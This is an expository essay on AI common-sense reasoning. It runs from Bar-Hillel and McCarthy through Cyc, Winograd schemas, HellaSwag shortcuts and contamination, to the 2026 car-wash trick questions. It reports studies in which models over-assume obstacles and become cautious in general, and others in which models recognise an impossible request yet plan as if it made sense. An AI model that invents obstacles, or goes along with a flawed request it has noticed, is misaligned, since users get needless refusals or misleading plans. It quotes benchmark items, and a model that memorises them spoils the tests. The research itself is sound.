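A rule of thumb and a general rule give the same answer until an unusual case comes up, which happens all the time in everyday life. People handle most of these cases with common sense, which is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that nearly all adults share, and the inferences they draw from it. A reader of Nora's story knows that a dog can reach a kitchen table, that eating a cake removes it from the plate, that a trip to a bakery can take less than an hour, and that Nora didn't see what happened while she was out. The story states none of these facts about space, causes, time and other minds.

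Researchers began trying to give computers common-sense knowledge in the 1950s. Since about 2010, they have also built well over a hundred benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing systems) to test for it.

### A box in a pen

Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* on a short story. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator may need different words for the two. English speakers choose the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same.

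He was answering Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, who had suggested in 1949 that a program could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that readers of John's story use a fact that isn't in the text, that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. He also compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that treats "inkstand" as a sign of writing will choose the writing pen both times, as will any program that works from a bag of words.

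Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this hopeless, because it would require a universal encyclopedia and because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and a machine would have to do the same.

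His prediction was too pessimistic. Current chatbots can explain the sentence about the box, although it is a poor test of them because people have been writing about it for more than 60 years. His analysis that common sense requires both a large stock of facts and a way of drawing new conclusions from them has lasted better.

### Getting to the airport

The computer scientist John McCarthy had already proposed a program for the second part. McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, counts a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. In his example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program has these facts:

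at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)

It also has a rule that "at" carries over from one place to the next:

if at(x, y) and at(y, z), then at(x, z)

The man is at the desk and the desk is at home, so the man is at home. Under other rules, a person can walk between two places inside anything walkable, such as a home, and, if he is at his car, can drive between two places inside anything drivable, such as a county. The program deduces that the man can walk to the car and, once there, drive to the airport, so it concludes that he should start walking.

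The whole argument takes 16 premises. McCarthy acknowledged that he could not fully explain how the program would pick those 16 from all the facts available to it.

Logic of this kind also has no way to change its mind. Write Γ for a set of premises, φ for a conclusion, ψ for any extra premise and ⊨ for "entails". In standard logic,

if Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ and ψ together ⊨ φ

When a program reasons by deduction, new information never cancels an old conclusion. If we add that the car's battery is flat, the program can still deduce that the man can drive to the airport. We could rewrite the driving rule to require a working battery, but it would also need exceptions for an empty tank, a lost key, a flooded road and countless other problems.

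People instead draw default inferences, which hold unless there is evidence against them. We assume that a bird can fly and withdraw the assumption when we learn that it is a penguin. Nora's story doesn't entail that the dog ate the cake. If we later read that a neighbour had apologised for helping himself to it, we would drop the conclusion about the dog, although every earlier sentence would still be true. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that even "every person has an older biological mother" holds only by default, because without exceptions the line of mothers would go back for ever.

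### Writing it all down

The largest attempt to build Bar-Hillel's impossible encyclopedia was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984. His team planned to take 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia and write down, in logic, their contents and all the background knowledge a reader would need to understand them. They expected this to take ten years.

Three decades later, in 2015, Davis and Marcus reviewed the results in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. The latest public version of Cyc contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. A version for researchers had about five million facts. Cyc had several reported applications, but nobody had published a systematic evaluation, so outsiders couldn't tell how much common sense it contained. One group that tried to use it found more than 20,000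 separate compartments of knowledge, nested up to 50 levels deep in places, some of them almost empty.

Lenat and Marcus later defended the approach. A system like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and where each fact came from, which is an advantage when a wrong answer has serious consequences. Language models can't reliably do either, and Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two kinds of system. But *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside its company as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

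Davis and Marcus explain why the task would have been hard for anyone. When a person sticks a pin into a carrot, we know that the hole is in the carrot and not in the pin, but hardly anyone has a stored fact about pins and carrots. We apply a more general rule, and it is difficult to say how general. The same rule might cover nails in wood and a finger through a knitted mitten, but it should not cover a pin in water, where the hole closes immediately.

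Another difficulty is that common sense includes a vast number of facts that are each rarely needed. For example, a robot waiter shouldn't serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. Few texts mention this, and the robot may need the fact only once. A program that covers the common facts soon looks promising, but then improves more and more slowly, and the work may bring little benefit until most of it is done.

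Common-sense facts are hard to collect automatically from text because people rarely write down what everyone knows. A speaker who follows Grice's principle of leaving out what adds no information would have no reason to mention that pins make holes in carrots. By June 2015, one program that had been gathering facts from the web since 2010 had found 9,047 instances of "amphibian" but none of "poem".

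Text can still contain such facts indirectly. A recipe that warns against pricking a sausage, or a story about a punctured tyre, relies on the fact that sharp things make holes in soft ones. Learning such facts would help a system predict the next word in millions of such texts. Davis and Marcus regarded the word statistics of 2015 as a crude substitute for common sense. Google Translate correctly translated "working" into German in "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working", but when they put a few words between the noun and the verb, it translated "working" as "functioning properly" for the electrician and "labouring" for the telephone. The failure was partly due to the distance between the words, which transformers handle much better, so it revealed a limit of that system more than of learning from text.

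### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he thought would require common sense. It consists of Winograd schemas, named after an example that Terry Winograd published in 1972. The best-known one is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

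The program has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, even though the sentences differ by only one word.

This design makes any cue that ignores the changed word useless. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun, or the one that is more common in English, will give the same answer to both sentences, which is right for exactly one of them. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so the program will score 50% on average.

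The changed word mustn't give the answer away either. Levesque excluded pairs like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and the same sentence with "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. He also excluded a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Trophies and suitcases can both be large or small, so counting which words occur together should help little. A reader seems to need to know that when A doesn't fit into B, either A is too large or B is too small. She also needs the word order, because the answers swap if it's the suitcase that doesn't fit in the trophy.

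People get 92% to 96% of such questions right in most studies. In the only contest, held in 2016, the organisers began with 60 ambiguous pronouns taken from books and other published texts, which they had intended as a warm-up. The best of six systems scored 58%, and none did much better than chance. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, then trace what happened on a standard set of 273 schema sentences:

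| | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Rules combined with web searches, 2018 | 57.1 |
| Language models older than the transformer, 2018 | 63.7 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 70.7 |
| BERT, trained further on similar sentences, May 2019 | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained further on similar sentences, November 2019 | 90.1 |
| GPT-3, without further training, 2020 | 88.3 |

A language model needs no special rules for this test. The experimenter replaces "it" with each noun and checks which version the model assigns a higher probability. If the full sentence is more probable with "the trophy is too large" than with "the suitcase is too large", the model's answer is the trophy.

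In a paper with Kocijan, several of the test's creators concluded that it had been beaten "without in fact reaching the larger target" of common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence, and the paper concedes that he was right.

Some of the sentences were easier than intended. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) examined whether high scores on such tests justify attributing common sense to a system, and found that simple word associations give the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees. But those 37 sentences are 14% of the set, so they can't explain a score of 90%.

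In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued that lenient scoring and leaked test material also helped explain the models' success. Under a stricter method, a system gets credit only when it gets both sentences of a pair right, so a program that always chooses the same noun scores 0% instead of 50%. Stricter scoring alone doesn't eliminate the success, because a system that gets 90% of the sentences right must get at least 80% of the pairs right. But the models' scores dropped considerably when Elazar's team also changed the training and the form of the task.

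Kocijan and colleagues' strongest objection is that a model trained to resolve pronouns might be able to use the fact about fitting only for pronouns, although the same fact applies to packing a van or programming a robot to load boxes. At the time, models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for their choice. This was good evidence against common sense in the specially trained models of 2019. It was weaker evidence against it in GPT-3, which had learned the task from general text, and it isn't evidence about later models.

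### Larger tests of the same kind

Davis could write only about three good schemas an hour. To build larger benchmarks, other researchers paid people online to write questions, or took existing texts and had a language model add wrong answers. Four of these benchmarks became standard:

- WinoGrande has about 44,000 questions modelled on Winograd schemas.
- HellaSwag gives the beginning of a description or a set of instructions and asks which of four endings fits best.
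- CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 questions with five possible answers. One that Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, quote asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall.
- PIQA asks which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. You squeeze the bottle first and then let go, so that it sucks up the yolk.

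The table shows the percentages of right answers given by people, by the best system in the paper that introduced each test, and by a leading system in 2021:

| | People | At publication | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (2019) | 94 | 79 | 91 |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 96 | 47 | 94 |
| CommonsenseQA (2018) | 89 | 56 | 89 |
| PIQA (2019) | 95 | 77 | 90 |

*HellaSwag* (2019) explains that its predecessor, SWAG, had seemed hard for models when the best of them scored below 60% and people scored 88%, but BERT soon reached 86%. For HellaSwag, the researchers therefore had a language model write many wrong endings and kept those that were hard for other models to reject. People then checked that these endings made no sense. In one question, a woman outside is chasing a dog to give it a bath, and the right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The paper argues that benchmarks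 need to change as models improve.

WinoGrande's designers filtered their questions too. They trained many simple classifiers on RoBERTa's vectors for the sentences and discarded questions that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right. This removed many questions with statistical cues, but Kocijan and colleagues found obvious flaws in what remained. In one question, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one of the two was square, and the test-taker must say which. The filter had also often removed only one sentence of a pair. By their count, 56% of the remaining questions had no partner, so they lacked the protection that made Levesque's design attractive.

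These benchmarks no longer tell the strongest models apart. Developers still report HellaSwag for smaller open models, such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, and use it to compare training methods. Research has largely moved to other topics. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) counted two papers from 2025 that dealt mainly with common sense and 19 that dealt mainly with mathematics.

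### Answering without the question

Pham's shuffling experiments had already suggested that models took shortcuts, such as relying on single words in film reviews. To show that a model uses a shortcut, researchers usually remove the information the task supposedly requires, or write new questions in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

In a popular test of language inference, a system must determine whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It was right 67% of the time, against 34% for always giving the most common answer.

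The cause was how people wrote the questions. Online workers read a photo caption and wrote one true sentence, one false sentence and one that might be true. A quick way to write a false sentence about people in a park is to say that nobody is there or that everyone is asleep. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" therefore became signs of a contradiction, whatever the caption said.

Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen used the other method in 2019. They suspected that models trained on language inference had learned to answer "entailed" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule usually works. For example, "The doctor and the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". But "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". They generated thousands of sentence pairs with this kind of overlap, and in half of them the first sentence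 entailed the second.

BERT had scored 84% on the ordinary test. On the new one, it got nearly all the entailed pairs right but fewer than one in five of the pairs that weren't entailed. It had access to word order but treated these sentences almost like bags of words. When the researchers added similar pairs to the training data, BERT did far better, so its design hadn't prevented it from learning the difference. The original training questions had contained so few counterexamples that missing the difference rarely led to a wrong answer.

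The argument test, where BERT nearly matched people and then fell to chance, is a similar case. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao measured how much the test's cue words helped BERT. Its best score was 77%, three points below that of untrained people. In 64% of the questions, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two options, and choosing that option was right 61% of the time. BERT still scored 71% when it saw only the two options, without the argument they were supposed to support. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each question with the claim negated, which made the other option correct. Each cue word now appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, and BERT's best score fell to 53%.

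This kind of experiment is much more informative than a low score alone because it identifies what the model was doing instead. The findings still apply only to the model and training that the researchers tested. The systems in all three examples were trained on thousands of questions from the same source as the test, which made it easy to learn the question writers' habits.

### An audit of HellaSwag

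A test can contain shortcuts even for models that have had no special training on it. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the HellaSwag endings without the beginnings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Replacing the beginnings with "Lorem ipsum" filler text had a similar effect. All ten models got the same 18% of the questions right from the endings alone.

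The wrong endings help explain this, since an early and much weaker language model wrote them. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 public test questions, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of people. In 85% of the questions, it found utterly implausible wording among the wrong endings, such as a recommendation of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. In 69% of the questions, at least one wrong ending contained a grammatical error or typo, compared with 24% for the right endings. A model can rule out such endings because they are bad English, without reasoning about the situation they describe.

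Leaked answers could also explain the effect, but two of the audit's findings make them less likely to be the main cause. Many of the unchanged choices were wrong, and a model that had memorised the answers would have got them right. The effect was also no stronger for questions that closely resembled those in HellaSwag's public training set.

The beginnings did help, though the figure of 68% might suggest otherwise. Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, chose the right ending 62% of the time without them and 84% of the time with them, so adding the beginnings corrected more than half of its mistakes. Roughly, guessing gives 25%, detecting bad endings raises this to about 62%, and relating the ending to the situation adds only another 22 points.

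The same comparison is possible for other benchmarks. These are the percentages of right answers that Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, gave with and without the question:

| | Guessing | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 64.6 | 79.2 |
| PIQA | 50 | 77.1 | 86.4 |
| Global PIQA, English part | 50 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 49.8 | 58.9 |

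PIQA has the same weakness as HellaSwag. If someone proposes to separate an egg with a hammer, you can reject the method without knowing much about the goal. Recognising an absurd method may take some knowledge of the world, so the score without the question isn't all due to bad grammar. Global PIQA is newer and more carefully edited, but its English part has only 100 questions, so the gap of five points is about five questions.

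WinoGrande looks best in this comparison simply because its answers are single words, such as two names, and there is no basis for choosing between them without the sentence. The check can't detect the cues inside the sentence that Kocijan and colleagues complained about. Gemma's 58.9% is also far below the 91% of 2021, but the earlier system had first trained on tens of thousands of similar questions. Training for a test can raise a score more than several years of general progress.

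### Test questions in the training data

Benchmarks are public, and language models learn from huge collections of web pages, so a model's training data may include the test questions, sometimes with their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and Anand and colleagues list it among the recurring problems in research on reasoning.

In 2020, OpenAI checked whether GPT-3's training text contained the test questions. The researchers found 132 Winograd schemas in it, in a different format from the one used in the test. When they left out every question their search had flagged, the score fell by only 2.6 percentage points. GPT-3 therefore hadn't relied mainly on copies that the search could detect, but such searches can miss a paraphrase or a discussion of the same example. Hundreds of articles have now explained why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, so a correct answer to that question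 is very little evidence of common sense.

Test designers can keep some questions secret, as Davis did with 60 schemas he wrote in 2015. They can also write new questions, or change old ones so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, as newer trick-question tests often do. Shuffling the answers, as Chizhov and colleagues did when they showed models all four endings, at least prevents a model from benefiting if it has memorised that the answer is "C".

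### What a high score is worth

A score is evidence of common sense only to the extent that a system without common sense would be unlikely to get it, so it is useful to compare scores with the best shortcut anyone has found. A score of 84% on HellaSwag looks impressive compared with guessing, but much less so compared with the score of a model that never sees the question. Errors in the test also begin to matter when scores are close to 100%. The audit found more than one acceptable ending in 8% of HellaSwag questions and a better ending than the official one in about 1%, so a model that scores 96% doesn't necessarily have more common sense than one that scores 94%.

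Kocijan and colleagues think their own mistake was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. People use knowledge of gratitude to work out who is "ungrateful" after one man has paid for another's education, so the designers expected any successful program to use it too. Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any large collection of short questions of a single type can test common sense adequately. That conclusion is reasonable for tests that come with matching training questions. But the models may still have learned something about fitting, gratitude, or dogs and baths, because Levesque's pairs rule out many simple explanations and GPT-3 did well on them without special training.

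Even a perfect pronoun test would cover only part of common sense. The original schemas rarely involve what one person believes about another's beliefs, and they barely cover practical crafts such as knitting, where soft materials behave differently from rigid ones. In 2023 Ernest Davis surveyed 139 common-sense benchmarks, of which 102 used text and the rest used pictures, video or simulated environments. He found that many contained poor questions and that some aspects of common sense had no benchmark. He concluded that there was no reliable way to measure how much common sense AI systems had.

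One remedy is to give up questions that a computer can easily mark. Kocijan and colleagues suggest having systems read a long document and answer in their own words. Leelawat and Griffin's test comes close to this. It adapts a detective board game in which players receive the evidence for a case piece by piece and explain what happened. The cases are between 1,900 and 4,000 words long, and there are no multiple-choice options to eliminate. The researchers graded the answers with an automatic marker, which they checked against human markers.

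Over nine months of 2025, the models' performance rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. Around half of the improvement came with models trained to reason before they answer. They were especially good at drawing conclusions early in a case, when there was little evidence, but did less well on the longest cases. Shortcuts like those used on HellaSwag can't explain these results, because the models had no badly written wrong answers to reject. But solving a detective story takes a particular kind of reasoning, and the writer deliberately supplies the clues, which are missing from an everyday situation like the cockroach in the wine glass.

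## Everyday questions that current models get wrong

Models from the same period as those that did well on detective stories could still get a one-line question wrong. In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, even though he needed to bring the car. The post spread widely, and researchers began to test how common such mistakes are and what causes them.

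### Walk or drive

The company Opper AI put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 42 of them chose walking. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then reports what happened when each model answered ten more times:

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

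The wrong answers gave good reasons for walking a short distance, such as saving fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through, although the car would still be at home.

Some of the right answers rested on poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar model generated the argument that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the ten later runs, its output repeated this argument each time but concluded that one should walk.

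Opper also had the question put to 10,000 people, who saw only the question and two buttons. Only 71.5% chose driving, which refutes the common claim that everyone sees the answer at once. Some of the others were probably careless, but carelessness can't explain why a model is wrong ten times out of ten.

The question is also odd, because someone who asks whether to walk or drive normally implies that both would work. A cooperative listener therefore has some reason to look for an interpretation in which walking makes sense, perhaps that the car is already there. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky similarly describes such puzzles as tests of whether a model can guess what the user intends. This defence would be stronger if the models had said they were assuming the car was there, but most only compared walking 50 metres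 with driving it.

Danilevsky adds that the example no longer works because models have learned it from the web, but this is only partly true. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll run after the company's original test, 22 models still chose walking and 12 chose driving. GPT-5.2 got the question wrong ten times out of ten in the original test but chose driving in another Opper poll. As with the trophy and the suitcase, a right answer to the famous version is now weak evidence of understanding.

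### When walking is the right answer

A model might answer "drive" simply because it leans towards driving, whether or not the trip requires the car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the car wash question with one about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine. If the model said "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, its answer should change for the gift card.

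They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the sensible choice, for instance by replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Human raters had to agree on the answers before any model saw the questions. The score for a model is

S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often it makes the more laborious choice, such as driving, when something requires it, and p(R) is how often it makes that choice when nothing does. A model that always drives has p(A) = 1, so a test made up only of questions like the original would give it full marks. But its p(R) is also 1, so S is 0. These are some of the results, with small discrepancies due to rounding:

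| | p(A) | p(R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real obstacle, but in almost a fifth of the other cases it behaved as if there were one. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested made this mistake more often than they overlooked a real obstacle. The human score is slightly inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. Still, the best model did about as well as people, which is better than one would expect from the car wash posts.

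Li and colleagues also looked at how seven models with public parameters weigh distance against the need for the car. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is right if the shop is near. If a model understood that the car has to be at the car wash, s should be negative at every distance. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape in all seven models, and the car wash only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount δ:

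s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) − δ

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, s was 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, and δ averaged 2.5. Subtracting δ from s gives −1.6 for the car wash, so driving was about five times as probable as walking. The model was right, but mainly because walking was only slightly favoured even for the coffee shop. For the other six models, walking was more probable than driving until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

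This resembles the way a word counter classifies a film review. The counter adds up the weights of all the cues, and no cue makes another irrelevant. But here the need for the car should make the distance irrelevant. The models had to answer immediately in this experiment, and a model that writes out its reasoning first may correct the error before it answers.

The same caution applies to Opper's results. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and older models, was right ten times out of ten, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. The smaller model may have understood the question better, or it may simply tend to recommend driving. One question isn't enough to tell which.

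### Larger collections of trick questions

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, extended the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories. One question is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock to get a boat repaired. Another is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, answering 80.3% correctly with extended thinking, a setting in which a model reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 39.7%.

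The average was only 40% in the two hardest categories, questions like the one about the car wash and questions about what someone can see from a given position. Two old models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, lowered the average by getting none of the car wash type right, so the other six must have averaged about 53%. The best model got 73%.

Extended thinking raised overall scores by about three points, but its effect varied between categories. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 33 points on indirect requests and sarcasm and lost 20 on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on simple physics. Tang calls this an "overthinking paradox", in which a model starts with the right answer and abandons it after further reasoning.

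The numbers are too small to support that. Each category has five questions. According to the paper, every model answered each question ten times, but the reported totals of 300 answers per model mean it was three times. Each category then has 15 answers per model, so a loss of 27 points is a loss of four correct answers. Overall, extended thinking added nine correct answers out of 300 for Claude and ten for GPT-5.4.

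BrainBench has no human comparison either. Tang writes that every human immediately sees that a rental car must be driven back, but more than a quarter of Opper's 10,000 people got a very similar question wrong. Another model marked the answers. Tang checked its marking against human markers, but the paper doesn't report how well they agreed. Such judges can fail badly. When Li and colleagues told one about the hidden obstacle, it marked nearly every correct answer as wrong in the versions without the obstacle.

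SimpleBench does have a human comparison, though a small one. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes it as 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Each question has six options, so guessing would give 17%, and every model answers the whole set five times. The instructions tell the model that it always picks the most realistic answer, which is something of a hint. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The best scores have risen quickly:

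| | Best model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 |

Models have passed the human baseline on SimpleBench. The first two scores come from SimpleBench's own leaderboard. The third, still just below the human average, comes from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, and its date comes from Doroshenko's newsletter. The last comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which lists GPT-6 Astra Pro just behind at 86.5%.

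The best model's lead over the human average is less than three points, which means little with so few answers. Nine people answered 25 questions each, and even if all 225 answers were independent, chance alone could move the human average by about five points in either direction. The table does show that the large gap of 2024 had closed within about two years.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

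A kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers weigh the same, though most people get this wrong the first time they are asked which is heavier. Two kilograms of feathers weigh more than one kilogram of metal, but when asked to compare them, early ChatGPT models often explained that the two weigh the same.

In one riddle, a surgeon can't operate on a boy because "he's my son". The boy's father has just died, so the surgeon must be his mother. When experimenters stated outright in the text that the surgeon was the boy's father, some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

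Pretraining makes such mistakes likely. A famous riddle appears many times in the training text with the same answer, so giving that answer nearly always lowers the penalty, and training does little to make a model sensitive to a changed word.

People make this kind of mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Nobody concludes from this that they don't know the story. They recognised the question and answered before checking every word, and they correct themselves at once if you point out the name.

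Models don't always recover so easily. IBM's article describes a video in which the comedian Phil Nguyen asks chatbots how to drink from a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The cup is upside down. ChatGPT said it was a novelty item and kept that answer after seeing a photograph. When Nguyen turned the cup over on camera, ChatGPT said it must be reversible. This is a single example, chosen because ChatGPT got it wrong.

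### Defining a concept and using it

In the 2025 study of Potemkin understanding, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94% of the time. But even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example of it. In one case, GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

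Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this undermines the use of human exams to test models. A few questions are enough to test a person's understanding of a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain the rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise it too, so the examiner needn't check. If models can misunderstand it in ways that people never do, a correct explanation is much weaker evidence that they understand it.

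This is a good argument about exams, but it is less clear what it implies about understanding. People can also define a sonnet without being able to write one, though they would usually notice if a line failed to rhyme. GPT-4o did notice when asked, so it seems to have had the relevant knowledge but not applied it while writing. The models were mostly from 2024, and many newer ones can check a draft before showing it to the user.

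Adrian de Wynter and Tangming Yuan found roughly the reverse in their study of debates. Language models debated coherently and persuasively, and often changed the minds of their opponents and the audience. People were more critical when they suspected they were dealing with an AI. But when the researchers asked models about the structure and context of such debates, the models couldn't show that they understood the debates. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that an agent doesn't need to know what it is talking about to argue convincingly.

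That conclusion fits Bender's warning about fluent text, but the study is weaker evidence that models don't understand debates. Analysing the structure of an argument is a specialised skill that many successful debaters lack. Similarly, a child can say "If I were you" correctly without knowing what a conditional is. To show that the models didn't follow the debate, one would want to find replies that missed the opponent's point.

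Together, the two studies show that a model can have the ability to talk about something without the ability to do it, or the reverse. Testing only one of these abilities can therefore be misleading.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A mistake like the one about the car wash has at least three possible explanations. The model may not have learned that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. It may have learned this but not use it when answering. Or it may use it but give more weight to a familiar pattern, such as walking short distances.

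Missing knowledge is the least plausible explanation. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a short instruction to reason in a fixed order (situation, task, action, result) before answering. It chose driving in all 100 trials and mentioned each time that the car had to be there, although the instruction contained no information about cars. When the same instruction was part of a much longer prompt, Claude was right 0% to 30% of the time, even though its knowledge of cars can't have changed between prompts.

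In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied the other two explanations with 1,145 questions that contain an impossible request. Examples include carrying water with a slotted spoon, filling up an electric car at a petrol station, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The questions also include numbers that make them look like calculation problems. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go on to plan as if the request made sense. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the twelve models scored below 30%.

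The models often identified the problem but went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this in 44% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 13.5%. This may have less to do with common sense than with training that rewards models for giving users what they ask for.

Wu and colleagues then asked models about the obstacle without the surrounding task, and the models could often state the fact they had failed to act on. The researchers conclude that the knowledge is present but suppressed. However, they ran this test on cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, so it would be surprising if the knowledge were missing. The experiment is less informative about the 31% of questions for which Claude Opus 4.7's answers never mentioned the obstacle.

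Li and colleagues provide better evidence that familiar patterns can draw models away from the facts. They wrote 19 everyday scenarios in three versions, with a strong, medium or weak misleading cue. Average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium and 84% with the weak. The models needed the same knowledge each time, so the cue must have caused the difference. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models did worse when a question contained more irrelevant numbers.

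Chris Hay, an IBM researcher, says that the models that fail are usually small or have extended thinking switched off. If the problem is that the model doesn't think of the relevant fact, more reasoning should help. It often does, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, got the car wash question right only twice in ten tries. A model can use its reasoning to compare fuel costs instead of finding the relevant fact.

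Better instructions don't always solve the problem either. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a set of questions with hidden obstacles. But its score S didn't improve on the matched pairs, where the obstacle was sometimes absent. The prompt had apparently made the model more cautious in general without making it better at telling when caution was necessary. Li and colleagues had planned twelve such comparisons in advance, and only one showed a real benefit. Claims that a good prompt reveals a model's hidden competence therefore need to be tested on pairs as well.

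### People are misled by content too

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people on logic problems whose content either supported or conflicted with the right answer. In the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers," for example, the conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, and the models made the same kind of mistake.

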